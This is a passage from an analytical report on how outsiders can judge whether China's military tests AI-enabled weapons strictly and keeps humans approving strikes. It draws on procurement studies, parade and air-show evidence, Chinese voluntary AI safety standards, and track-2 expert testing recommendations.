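Before any new evidence, the chance of strict fielding is the average of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.467.

Now PLA Daily prints another warning. Because the views started out equal, we can find their new probabilities by dividing each chance of a warning by the total, 2.6. That gives 0.9/2.6 = 0.346 for restraint, the same for a message abroad, and 0.8/2.6 = 0.308 for a bid for resources. The chance of strict fielding becomes

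0.346 × 0.7 + 0.346 × 0.3 + 0.308 × 0.4 = 0.469.

So the article raises the estimate by about 0.002. Ten such articles would raise it only to 0.487, even if they were independent, which they wouldn't be. No number of them could raise it above 0.5, because they don't help distinguish restraint from a message meant for foreign audiences.

If instead we learn that the PLA halted a program after it failed reliability tests, the total to divide by is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.7, and the chance of strict fielding becomes

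0.714 × 0.7 + 0.071 × 0.3 + 0.214 × 0.4 = 0.607.

This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. An institute that wants another round of research money might welcome a halt to its program, so the chance of a halt under the funding view could be 0.4 rather than 0.15. With that change, the same news would move the estimate only to 0.553.

The calculation also doesn't count halting a program that fails its tests as an example of strict fielding. It uses the halt only as evidence of why people write warnings, so it could never raise the estimate above 0.7, even if we became certain that the restraint view was right. Suppose that, under each view, a strict PLA is three times as likely as a lax one to halt a program, and that the overall chances of a halt are unchanged. Then the halt raises the chance of strict fielding to 0.81. Good evidence about the PLA's conduct can therefore help more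 in predicting what it will field than a complete explanation of its articles.

### When the views overlap

The calculation treats the three views as mutually exclusive, but one article can have several motives. Three motives allow seven combinations of one or more, and a careful analyst would assign a probability to each.

A fourth possibility is that the authors are sincere and also want money. If this mixed motive gives a 0.6 chance of strict fielding and a 0.4 chance of a halt, and all four possibilities start at one quarter, then the chance of strict fielding starts at 0.5 and a halt raises it to 0.605. That is almost the same final figure as with three possibilities, but the halt does less to identify the motive, since pure restraint now has a probability of 0.455 and the mixed motive has 0.364.

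This seems to be a common difficulty with Chinese official writing. In *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, a study of the South China Sea arbitration, Chubb and Wang (2023) ask whether governments play up foreign crises at home to mobilize, threaten, divert or pacify. One campaign could easily do several of these.

All three views may also be wrong. Andrew Chubb had earlier considered why some PLA officers make hawkish public statements. An article on the Jamestown Foundation's *Andrew Chubb* page argues that these officers were not irrelevant loudmouths, were not fighting for a faction, and did not speak for the PLA on foreign policy. Some AI warnings might likewise have a more ordinary origin than the three views suggest, such as an editor needing an article on technology.

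### What silence means

Outsiders may never hear of a halted program. If they heard of every halt, hearing of none would be evidence against restraint and would lower the chance of strict fielding from 0.467 to 0.424. If they heard of only one halt in ten, hearing of none would lower it only to 0.463. The second case is probably closer to the truth, so a lack of reported halts is probably almost worthless as evidence.

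Heuer lists four reasons why expected evidence might be missing: the event didn't happen, nobody could normally observe it, someone is hiding it, or nobody looked. The last reason deserves more attention than it usually gets for PLA weapons tests. Researchers have searched hundreds of journal articles for warnings, but that search won't find other evidence, such as a canceled contract.

A lack of published warnings is similarly ambiguous. Lim found no PLA Daily article linking the purges to bad AI data, and says this may be because nobody in the PLA has noticed the problem or because nobody can publish it, since that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Lim says that open sources can't settle which is true, but that the second possibility still matters because the PLA can't use its newspaper to work on a problem that can't be mentioned there. That is right, but the PLA could still be working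 on it in classified reports.

The same applies to the fact that the journals contain almost no requests for delay. If half of all engineers wanted to postpone a swarm and one in fifty of those would say so in print, a survey of 59 articles would probably find no such request.

### How censorship changes the evidence

Chinese rules on military information suppress bad news more than good news. The restrictions on online posts, in force since March 2025, cover weapons testing, but Jiang (2025) reports in *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* that they encourage posts about achievements in military modernization. The public is therefore likely to hear about a successful swarm demonstration but not a failed trial, so an analyst who counts reported successes and failures will overestimate how often Chinese drones work.

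Accidents will be especially hard to interpret. Under the rules, government departments and websites must release and repost "authoritative information" in an emergency involving the military. If a swarm hit the coastal brigade's own trucks, the first account might be the only one, and it would probably look similar whether the PLA then grounded the drones or flew them the next day.

The rules also make it risky to compare one year with another. If complaints about testing become rarer after March 2025, testing may have improved, authors may have become more careful, or websites may have removed the articles. Jamestown Foundation's *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* suggests that leaks, disinformation or content that had reduced support for the military may have prompted the rules. None of these has much to do with AI, so the rules are poor evidence that China is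 hiding unsafe weapons.

Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) expected the rules to restrict open-source evidence about the PLA. Some of that evidence has since become harder to check. Probasco and colleagues say that the procurement notices they studied are no longer online, and they don't cite individual notices because the notices are sensitive. Their collection included no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapons systems in it. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to see the contracts where a fielding standard for an intelligent missile would most probably appear.

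A hidden halt might still leave traces. The PLA might advertise twice for the same component, a delivery might not arrive, or a brigade might turn up at an exercise with its old drones. Each clue is weak, and Heuer's work suggests that analysts will tend to explain such clues away one at a time. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, says that American intelligence agencies found this problem when they reviewed their performance before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Analysts had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not reconsidered the evidence as a whole.

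Together, the three weak clues would raise the probability of restraint from one third to 0.8, and the chance of strict fielding to 0.63, if they were independent and each were twice as likely under restraint as under either other view. That is slightly more than the confirmed halt produced in the first calculation. But the clues might well not be independent, since a supplier's bankruptcy could cause all three.

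### Evidence that Beijing wants foreigners to see

Some public evidence was released deliberately. At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, for example, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) says the display signaled how the PLA intends to use new technology. The parade did not test the systems' reliability, and a vehicle that drove in it may still fail when an enemy jams it.

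Exercises are better evidence, because units practice what they expect to do, but they may also be meant to impress observers. When China held its Joint Sword-2024A exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, governments could not tell whether it was political signaling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war, according to RSIS (2026). If state television showed an officer approving every target in a swarm exercise, the approvals could be normal PLA procedure or staged for the camera.

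A publicly announced halt could be evidence against strict fielding, because a government that mainly wanted to impress foreigners would have a reason to announce a halt or stage one. Suppose the chance of hearing about a halt is 0.2 under that view. Suppose also that outsiders learn of only one halt in ten under the restraint and funding views, so the chances there are 0.05 and 0.015. News of a halt would then lower the chance of strict fielding from 0.467 to 0.381. The same news from a source that Beijing didn't control could raise it.

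Heuer found that deceiving people is much easier when the deception reinforces what they already believe than when it has to change their minds. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he showed it. An American official who already thinks China is reckless would be just as slow to believe in a real halt, while a staged halt would easily fool an official who thinks the PLA is cautious.

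Suspecting deception everywhere would be a mistake, though. Heuer points out that people tend to overestimate how common successful deceptions are because they are memorable. But he also warns against ruling deception out just because there is no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. It is more useful to ask how much the PLA would have to give up to fake the evidence. It would give up very little by falsely announcing that a swarm had failed its tests. If it kept the drones away from the coastal brigade for a year, it would lose a year of training with them, so an announcement would deserve much more weight if the brigade were still exercising without its swarm twelve months later.

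## What the Chinese military is buying and deploying

Buying a system takes money and training time, so the PLA's purchases are harder to fake than its announcements. The fullest public evidence on its purchases is the February 2026 study by Probasco and colleagues, which covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. The requests show the PLA trying out AI in nearly every kind of military work. But a request is only the start of a purchase, and the PLA's requests, parades and exercises reveal little about who would approve a strike.

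### How the researchers chose the notices

The three researchers, all at CSET, used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the documents they picked out. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

The definition of "AI-related" is broad. A notice qualified if it might involve AI software, hardware that could support such software, or data collection and labeling. The 9,000 notices therefore include some for virtual reality platforms and factory equipment. Some purchases may also appear twice, because the PLA can announce a planned purchase and later publish an open tender for it.

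This makes growth hard to measure. An earlier CSET study analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, while the newer one counts 9,000 requests from two years, so comparing them doesn't show that the PLA's demand for AI has grown 26-fold. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* mentions a companion study of 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Several notices can lead to one award, and the PLA may not publish every award, so dividing 2,857 by 9,000 wouldn't give a success rate.

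The study's best-known gaps are classified documents and major weapons, but its limited coverage of robots and autonomous vehicles matters just as much here. The researchers set aside most notices about these machines for later papers, keeping only those where the machine had a task such as reconnaissance or relaying communications. If a PLA unit published a request for a swarm like the coastal brigade's, the notice may be in their collection without having affected their findings.

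### What PLA units asked for

Many of the requests were for decision support systems. Some of this software would predict unrest, political tensions or natural disasters from news, social media and business data. Other systems would help officers allocate resources, set objectives and coordinate different parts of the force. (The researchers think the PLA wants these tools partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment.)

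One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. The study doesn't say whether the aircraft would be armed or how autonomous they would be.

PLA units also wanted help with targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment. The requests included software to recognize camouflaged soldiers and drone-mounted lasers to mark targets for missiles. The requests closest to intelligent weapons were for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and to improve torpedo homing, because both would operate after launch.

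*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later paper by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a 2025 request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools built on DeepSeek models. So PLA units were ordering language models, in at least one case to direct vehicles, while PLA researchers were warning that such models present false statements as true.

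### Testing and human control in the notices

Some notices do set standards. Besides the accuracy figures for security cameras, one document required cameras that could detect people and small drones more than three kilometers away. A request for software to detect deepfakes called for three benchmark datasets.

Probasco and colleagues quote no minimum performance standard for targeting software and no requirement that it work under jamming, but the notices they studied may contain such requirements. When it was unclear whether a notice concerned targeting or surveillance, the researchers looked at clues such as the quality of data it required, which is usually higher for guiding munitions. Some notices therefore contain more about technical standards than the researchers report.

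Neither the study nor the follow-up by McFaul and Bresnick mentions a notice that requires a person to approve a strike. That isn't surprising for most of this software. A program that finds and tracks a ship, for example, runs before anyone decides whether to sink it, so a rule about approval would more naturally appear in a weapon's own specifications or in orders to the unit. The researchers also set out to describe what the PLA is seeking, and they don't report having searched for clauses about human control. Someone with access to the collection could search it for terms such as "manual confirmation", starting with the notices on autonomous vehicles.

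### What a six-month deadline means

Many notices gave the winning company only three to six months after signing the contract to finish the work, and most budgets were fairly small. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, and that it may not expect much from any single project.

A six-month deadline doesn't show whether the PLA is being reckless or careful. Six months may be too short to develop and properly test targeting software for a swarm. But buying ten cheap prototypes and throwing nine away could be careful, because the PLA would find out what fails before paying for a whole fleet. The deadline also covers only the company's work, and the PLA could spend another three years on trials after delivery. For some purchases, six months involves neither rushing nor experimenting. A company can install cameras and gates at a base in that time,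 for example, and the study doesn't break the deadlines down by type of system.

Small, cheap trials can also lead a military to choose a bad weapon, even without time pressure. In a test on only 20 trucks, software with a true recognition rate of 85 percent has about an 18 percent chance of meeting a 95 percent standard. If a PLA laboratory tests ten such prototypes, the chance that at least one passes is about 85 percent. With 200 trucks per test, that chance would be less than one in 1,000. A force that tested this many prototypes would need larger tests than a force that bought one system, or would at least need to retest the winner.

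Knowing what happened after the six months would help show whether the PLA was acting in haste or experimenting carefully. A large order straight after delivery would suggest haste, while another round of small contracts would suggest further experiment. The buyer also matters, because a research institute that orders one prototype probably wants to study it, while a brigade that orders forty, with spare parts and operator training, probably wants to use them. The short deadline would be much less worrying if the PLA held back the final payment until the software passed a trial under jamming.

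The published studies don't supply these facts. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well the products worked or whether any went into use. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't support comprehensive claims about adoption, but they conclude that there is "little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI.

*China's AI Arsenal*, the three researchers' article in *Foreign Affairs*, goes further and says that "the PLA is delivering". Its examples are swarms that the PLA is developing and robots that it has asked companies to build, which show ordering more than delivery. The article is more careful later, when it says that deploying autonomous drones in a contested battle is much harder than developing them, partly because a force must also train operators quickly and avoid destroying its own drones.

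### What the PLA has shown, tried and fielded

A system shown in a parade may be years from service, or may never enter it. The table separates display from trials and fielding for the main systems China had shown by early December 2026.

| System | What China has shown | Stage | Evidence about human approval of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles, drones and jets at the September 2025 parade | The machines themselves | Display | None, since a parade involves no strikes |
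| Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System | Use in a PLA exercise | Trial | A company video leaves the command to fire to people |
| Atlas drone swarm | A full demonstration on state television | Trial | One operator for up to 96 drones, which makes separate approvals slow |
| GJ-21 stealth drone | Launch from a ship and return to it | Trial | None from a launch and landing |
| GJ-3A armed drone | Air force surveillance missions | Fielding, according to state television | None, since the mission was surveillance |
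| CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones | Aircraft at the December 2026 Zhuhai air show | Display | None from an exhibit |

The most specific evidence about human approval comes from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) reports that a Norinco system sent out drones during an exercise, used their data to track targets, planned strikes, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. According to a video shown at the company's stand at the Zhuhai show in November 2024, the system did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

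This is encouraging, but it comes from an advertisement. It is also unclear whether one command covers a single target or a whole plan, including follow-up strikes. Even an officer who approves every target chooses from a list the software made and relies on the software's picture of the battlefield.

The Atlas swarm may be closer to service. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports on a September article by a research institute of CETC, which makes Atlas. The institute wrote that China was speeding up its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment. It also cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and sensibly proposed judging swarms by five abilities, including survivability and decision-making. However, a manufacturer's forecast of deployment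 doesn't show that any brigade has the system.

Other trials have tested flight more than combat. On October 30, Trevithick (2026) reported China's claim that the GJ-21 had taken off from an amphibious assault ship and landed on it again (*Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076 Amphibious Assault*). Landing on a moving ship is a difficult test of flight control, but a drone that can do it may still mistake a ferry for a warship. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) describes an even earlier stage, in which fighter pilots practice with simulated unmanned wingmen.

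The evidence of fielding is strongest for the GJ-3A, the drone with the least obvious connection to AI. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 state television showed the GJ-3A working with two reconnaissance drones to supply intelligence to the army, navy and rocket force. The narrator described the GJ-3A taking over from the other two aircraft to continue tracking and surveillance. The GJ-3A carries weapons, but a remote crew can choose every target for a drone of this kind. Its entry into service is therefore little evidence of how the PLA would field a weapon that chooses its own targets.

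### The Zhuhai air show

The 2026 Zhuhai air show opened on December 7. China Military's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026) counts more than 460 pieces of equipment in the weapons hall alone, over 30 percent of them new or upgraded. The organizers gave unmanned systems a separate zone, according to Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026).

Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, reports that the manufacturer planned to bring "full-scale operational units" of the CH-7 and CH-9. This probably means working aircraft rather than mock-ups, but it doesn't show whether any PLA squadron flies them. Zhao also notes that the show is a chance to see export models in particular, so a feature on display may reflect what foreign customers want, and the PLA may never buy it.

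Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China's biennial air show* (2026) says China wanted to sell weapons and to show strength to its own public and foreign governments. CNA's *China showcases stealth fighters, drones at biggest air show* (2026) says American officers attended the opening day, 18 days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Showing them AI weapons doesn't break any promise to keep humans involved, since an exhibit can't reveal who would approve a weapon's strikes. But it seems unlikely to persuade them that China has doubts about such weapons.

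Some exhibits suggest that price could affect the fielding standard. Deng (2026), in *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, describes two new low-cost drones designed for mass production. Writing about the PLA's robotic "wolves", FDD's *China’s War Wolves* (2026) argues that a force that can afford to lose machines may accept more losses and more uncertainty. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group.)

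Accepting a higher failure rate from cheap drones seems reasonable when the failures are breakdowns. If 20 out of 100 drones fall into the sea, a brigade can launch 125 and still have about 100 over the coast. But a cheap drone that attacks the brigade's own trucks does as much damage as an expensive one with the same warhead. The PLA could reasonably demand less reliability from cheap drones while being just as strict about whether it can stop them.

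### Xi's call for more unmanned systems and more testing

On July 30, 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should make more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and gradually build "an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation".

Xi's remarks carry more authority than any PLA Daily essay, but an analyst could quote parts of them to show either that China is racing ahead or that it is careful. In Xinhua's account, Xi doesn't say that systems must pass tests before units receive them, and he doesn't mention human approval of strikes. He does urge the PLA to meet its 2027 centenary goals, which gives commanders a reason to field new equipment by then, even if trials are incomplete.

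Combat-oriented testing is also difficult for a force that isn't fighting. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes China's study of the war as the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China isn't in it. PLA engineers can read about Russian jamming, but they can't test their own swarm against it every week and fix the problems they find.

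One lesson that PLA writers have drawn from Ukraine could weaken human control. In November 2026, DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* reported on PLA Daily writers who think drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. They pointed to Delta, a Ukrainian decision support system. American analysts doubted that the Party would let junior officers make more decisions. If the writers and the analysts are both right, the PLA might try to gain speed by having a senior officer approve a whole area in advance and letting the drones choose targets inside it. The decision would then formally stay with senior officers. This is a guess about incentives, and neither Xi's speech nor the procurement studies show any sign of such a rule.

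### Do the purchases contradict the warnings?

The PLA's purchases contradict the warnings only if the warnings were calls to wait. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) says the PLA had already invested heavily in AI-enabled unmanned systems and swarms before the war in Ukraine. Some of the authors Bresnick surveyed were publishing their doubts during the same period. Those doubts evidently didn't stop the spending, but most of these authors wanted more research and better equipment, and the PLA has been ordering both.

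Some of the purchases match the complaints. Engineers writing in the journals from 2020 to 2022 worried about poor communications, weak sensors and too little data. In 2023 and 2024, PLA units asked for algorithms to counter enemy jamming, AI to improve weak signals from individual sensors, and systems to collect and store large amounts of ocean data. This suggests that the engineers were describing problems the PLA takes seriously enough to spend money on. It doesn't prove that the buyers read the journals, since they could have run into the same problems themselves.

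The PLA's requests match the warnings less closely on explainability, one of the most common complaints. Probasco and colleagues describe no request for targeting software that would show an officer why it had labeled something a warship. The nearest example is a request to display network traffic so that operators could spot anomalies more easily. PLA laboratories may be working on explainability, or the requests may be classified. But from the public record, the PLA seems more eager to buy AI that detects targets farther away and connects more drones than AI that shows officers the reasons for its output.

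The gap between stated principle and public evidence is widest on the commander's final authority. PLA Daily regularly asserts this principle, but the most specific public evidence of how a Chinese strike system applies it is a video from a sales stand.

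## Chinese rules for testing intelligent weapons and how well they are enforced

No public Chinese rule seems to set a compulsory pass mark for intelligent weapons. The PLA has binding rules for testing equipment in general, but most of them are secret. A Chinese learned society has published detailed standards for testing AI, but they are not binding. A sales video can show who gives the command to fire, but not how reliably a weapon had to recognize its targets before the PLA accepted it.

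### How the PLA tests equipment

New PLA equipment goes through performance trials, operational trials and assessment in service. Performance trials test whether it meets its technical specification. Operational trials test whether troops could do their job with it in a war, and assessment in service continues after units receive it. For the coastal brigade's drones, a performance trial might measure how many parked trucks they recognize. An operational trial might add jamming and decoys, and assessment in service might show that salt has clouded the cameras after six months.

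Operational trials are the tests most likely to expose the faults Chinese engineers warn about. Wang Zhi (2019), in *Operational Trials of Electronic Warfare Equipment Abroad*, defines them as tests of effectiveness and suitability against an opponent, in conditions close to real combat. Wang worked for a PLA unit and wanted better regulations, facilities and staff for such trials. They were still fairly new to the PLA. *Analysis of Operational Test and Case Evaluation of USAF Space Equipment* (2020) describes them as a newly required step that is extremely difficult for space equipment. The paper examines American methods partly to help Chinese equipment get through the trials and enter service quickly.

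Some PLA engineers hope to save time with simulation. In *Digital Equipment Testing in the Context of IT-based Warfare* (2024), Zhong Yue, Zhang Zhuanghe and Wu Jiaji built a digital operational trial for a tank and found it quicker and cheaper than a live one. A simulated swarm could face thousands of combinations of weather and decoys, but only the kinds of jamming that engineers had thought to program.

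The testing regulation Xi signed in February 2022 governs this work. It has 56 articles in 11 chapters and is the "fundamental rule" on the subject, according to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022). The announcement lists general topics, such as management, but gives no test scores. Chan's *China’s military ‘gets final say on weapons’ with new combat-readiness rules* quotes Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, who thought the regulation's main purpose was to let the PLA, as the consumer of the weapons, make the final decision.

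This should help if arms companies had too much influence over tests of their own products. But the PLA is the customer and may want weapons quickly. Testing becomes stricter only if PLA testers can reject a weapon that PLA commanders want, and public accounts of the regulation don't show whether they can.

China does set numerical thresholds for some conventional weapons. Chen reports in *China steps up number of missile tests in drive to boost reliability* that new air-to-air missiles now need 15 test flights before mass production, up from eight. If every shot has to hit, a missile with a true hit rate of 85 percent has a 9 percent chance of passing, down from 27 percent under the old rule. Such a missile is easier to test than a swarm because the testers know which target it should hit.

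Once the factory starts delivering, military representatives inspect the equipment under a 2023 military standard, *Requirements for Equipment Inspection and Acceptance*. Inspectors can catch a drone with a faulty motor this way, but they are much less likely to catch software that mistakes buses for trucks in fog unless the contract or specification mentions fog.

### Whether the rules cover AI

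None of the public summaries explains how to test AI. EurAsian Times reports, citing Xinhua, that new weapons must be able to respond to AI-driven warfare. That requirement concerns the kind of war a weapon may be used in, so a weapon without AI could meet it.

In 2025, Xi signed revised regulations on military equipment research. CGTN's *Xi Jinping signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control, acceptance procedures, safety and cost among their subjects. Naval Technology noted that the defense ministry gave few other details. Either regulation could contain unpublished articles on AI.

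Legal reviews are just as hard for outsiders to examine. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but not to publish their findings, and few do. Gerald Mako calls China's reviews opaque, and China does not appear to have published one for an intelligent weapon.

A legal reviewer also depends on the testers. He can't judge whether a swarm can distinguish military trucks from civilian buses unless he knows how often it confuses them, and in what conditions. If the only trial took place in clear weather with parked trucks, his review could be nearly worthless even if he followed every procedure.

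### The voluntary standards for AI

The most detailed public Chinese guidance comes from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society that issued a series of standards in autumn 2025. One of them, *Technical Requirements for Functional Safety of Complex Intelligent Systems* (T/CICC 35018), is about preventing machines that use AI from causing unacceptable harm. Its drafters include Beihang University, CETC's information science academy, and institutes from the shipbuilding, ordnance and aviation industries.

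Their most useful proposal is an independent safety monitor that runs beside the AI and is simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically how it will behave. The monitor compares each of the AI's outputs with preset limits. If an output breaks a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a cautious fallback.

In the coastal brigade's case, engineers could give each drone's monitor the boundaries of the ten-kilometer box. If the targeting software chose a truck outside the box, the monitor would cancel the attack and send the drone to circle offshore. The monitor would not need a radio link, so it would still work under jamming. This would partly address the worry about weapons that nobody can stop.

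The monitor would do much less to stop weapons from picking the wrong target. It can check coordinates and time limits because those checks are simple. To tell a bus from a truck, it would need its own neural network, and engineers could no longer easily prove what it would do. It could keep drones away from the brigade's own trucks if it had their current locations, but jamming might leave it with locations that are an hour old. Having a monitor overrule the weapon also would not give a human any say in the strike.

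The same standard contains formulas for measuring how well the AI and its operators perform. The examples in this table are invented.

| Measure | How testers calculate it | Example for a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | From the system's request for help until a person's first stable, effective control input | The drone asks at 12:00:00 and the operator has control at 12:00:09, so 9 seconds |
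| Calibration error | The average gap between the AI's stated confidence and its actual accuracy | The software is 95 percent confident about 100 trucks and right about 80, so 0.15 |
| Performance decline | The fall in the score since before deployment, divided by the earlier score | Recognition falls from 95 percent on the range to 76 percent on the coast, so 0.20 |
| Violation rate | Breaches of preset safety rules per hour or per unit of distance | 3 breaches in 60 flight hours, so 0.05 per hour |

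The standard sets no limit for any of these measures, so an operator who needs 9 seconds to take over neither passes nor fails. Scoring takeover time can also reward haste, because an officer who takes control in one second without understanding the situation would score better than one who spends ten seconds checking it.

Much of this comes from civilian engineering. The takeover formula refers to a human driver, the references include standards for cars and medical devices, and the drafters discuss pedestrian detection but not strikes or who approves them. The standard is not for weapons, but it could easily influence military work, since the drafters' employers make weapons and the references also include one Chinese military guideline on software safety.

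After every update to the software or the AI model, the standard requires engineers to analyze the effects and repeat a full set of tests to make sure that the old safety functions still work. This would be awkward for the PLA because the "military agents" that PLA Daily described in August 2026 keep learning during combat. If a swarm retrained itself every night of a war, its operators would have to repeat the full set of tests every day to comply with the standard.

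### A standard for groups of drones

The society's standard for testing groups of unmanned aircraft, vehicles and boats, *Collaborative Awareness, Decision-making, and Control for Unmanned Systems* (T/CICC 02008), comes closer to military testing. Engineers first simulate the whole group, then connect real onboard computers and other hardware to the simulation (hardware-in-the-loop testing), and finally test the real machines outdoors. The results of each stage must pass review before the next one begins.

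The tests cover groups of 2 to 8, 9 to 20, and more than 20 machines. The conditions include failed machines, loss of satellite navigation, and communication delays from 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour travels about 56 meters in 2 seconds. The group has to work on a sunny day, in rain at dusk, and in fog at night, at a minimum. The test site needs moving and stationary targets, a mock town, and equipment for jamming radio signals and cameras.

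These conditions are much harder than those the coastal brigade's swarm faced in its test. A brigade commander should prefer drones that had been tested under them.

But the standard sets no minimum score for the drones. Its numerical limits apply to the test equipment and the data. For example, testers may lose no more than 1 percent of their data, and status reports must arrive within 200 milliseconds. Testers record how many targets the group recognizes and how often it correctly judges an enemy's intentions, but a recognition rate of 40 percent would not violate the standard. The reviewers between stages must get their idea of what is good enough from somewhere else, perhaps a contract, a companion standard on effectiveness, or their own judgment. The standard also doesn't require a person to approve strikes.

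The size categories are also crude. A test with 21 drones falls into the same category as one with 96, the most that one operator of CETC's Atlas has controlled. But the number of pairs of drones that might collide or interfere with each other rises from 210 with 21 drones to 4,560 with 96.

Even the instructions for the most important measurement, the recognition rate, contain a mistake. Testers should divide the number of correctly recognized targets by the number of targets present, but the table of definitions describes the first number as the targets present and the second as the tasks completed. This looks like a copying error, since the same phrase about completed tasks appears correctly in a later table. Any competent engineer would see what the drafters meant, but the mistake suggests that few people had tried to fill in the form before the society published it.

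Two companion standards contain more on pass marks and human intervention. *Technical Requirements for Testability of Complex Intelligent Systems* (T/CICC 35019) grades systems from A to E and fails those that score below 0.60. The score measures how easy a system is to test, not how well it works. It is a weighted average of nine qualities, with weights chosen by experts, so a good average can hide a serious gap. With equal weights, a system with full marks for eight qualities and zero for test coverage would score 0.89 and get a B, which is supposed to mean that tests cover nearly every situation.

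*Technical Requirements for Reliability of Complex Intelligent Systems* (T/CICC 35012) requires developers to plan for cases where the AI has low confidence in an output. They can choose human intervention, an automatic recheck, or a conservative decision by the machine. An error that the AI makes with high confidence may not trigger any of these responses.

### What would make a standard binding

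Developers can adopt a society's standard in full, in part, or not at all. Military standards carry more weight because PLA representatives apply them when they accept equipment. The 2023 inspection standard, for instance, came from a bureau of the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department and cites the commission's rules on supervising contracts.

The PLA could make the society's standards compulsory for a supplier by writing them into a contract, but it would have to add the numbers the standards leave out, such as 95 percent recognition at night, in fog, with a 2-second delay. The procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, before the society issued these standards, so they can't show whether this has happened.

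The arms companies' involvement is some evidence that their engineers take the problem of unreliable AI seriously. It also gives the companies a chance to shape any later military standard to suit their products. It will be easier to judge which of these matters more if someone fills in the missing pass marks, because companies risk little by supporting a test that has none.

### What Chinese and foreign experts agreed

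Chinese experts have accepted more demanding principles in unofficial talks. In December 2024 a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a paper on testing military AI after almost two years of discussion. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes the talks as "track 2", meaning that the participants did not represent their governments. Academics and former officials had attended earlier meetings. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group.)

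The experts set out 22 recommendations in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) Several address gaps in the Chinese standards:

- Testers should find out whether operators can really supervise the system in operational conditions, and targeting decisions should remain the responsibility of human commanders and operators.
- Developers of weapon controls and critical decision support systems that use generative AI should specify limits on errors, and keep errors within them.
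- Militaries should test a system again before they use it in a different environment, and take special care with systems that keep learning after deployment.
- Governments should publish some of their testing methods and consider publishing their standards for legal reviews.
- Until they have more experience, states should follow a precautionary principle of "caution, pause, and review".

The recommendation on supervision is better than a rule that only requires a human to approve each strike. Testers who watched the coastal brigade's duty officer approve boxes within a few seconds would probably have concluded that he wasn't supervising anything. Responsibility for targeting is a vaguer standard, since an officer can be responsible for a strike even if a drone chose the target.

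The call for pause and review goes further than most Chinese military writing, which rarely recommends delay. But the Chinese participants gave up little by agreeing to it, because they could not commit the PLA and the paper leaves open which practices, if any, should become binding. The paper is good evidence that some Chinese experts understand what a strict fielding standard would involve, but weak evidence that the PLA has one. The same is true of the American participants and the Pentagon.

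### Corruption and the purges

Strict testing rules do little if companies can bribe inspectors to ignore them. The conviction of Tan Ruisong, the former chairman of the aircraft maker AVIC, showed that corruption had reached the top of the state arms industry. There has also been corruption on the military side of procurement. Li Shangfu headed the Equipment Development Department from 2017 to 2022, so he was in charge when Xi signed the testing regulation. He later became defense minister, and in 2024 the Party expelled him for bribery.

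These cases don't show that anyone took a bribe to pass a weapon in testing. If a company bribes an official to win a contract, the PLA may end up with the worse of two drones, though that drone still has to pass its trials. But if the company bribes a tester, the PLA can no longer rely much on the trial results. The public accusations are usually too vague to tell which of these happened, or whether an AI system was involved.

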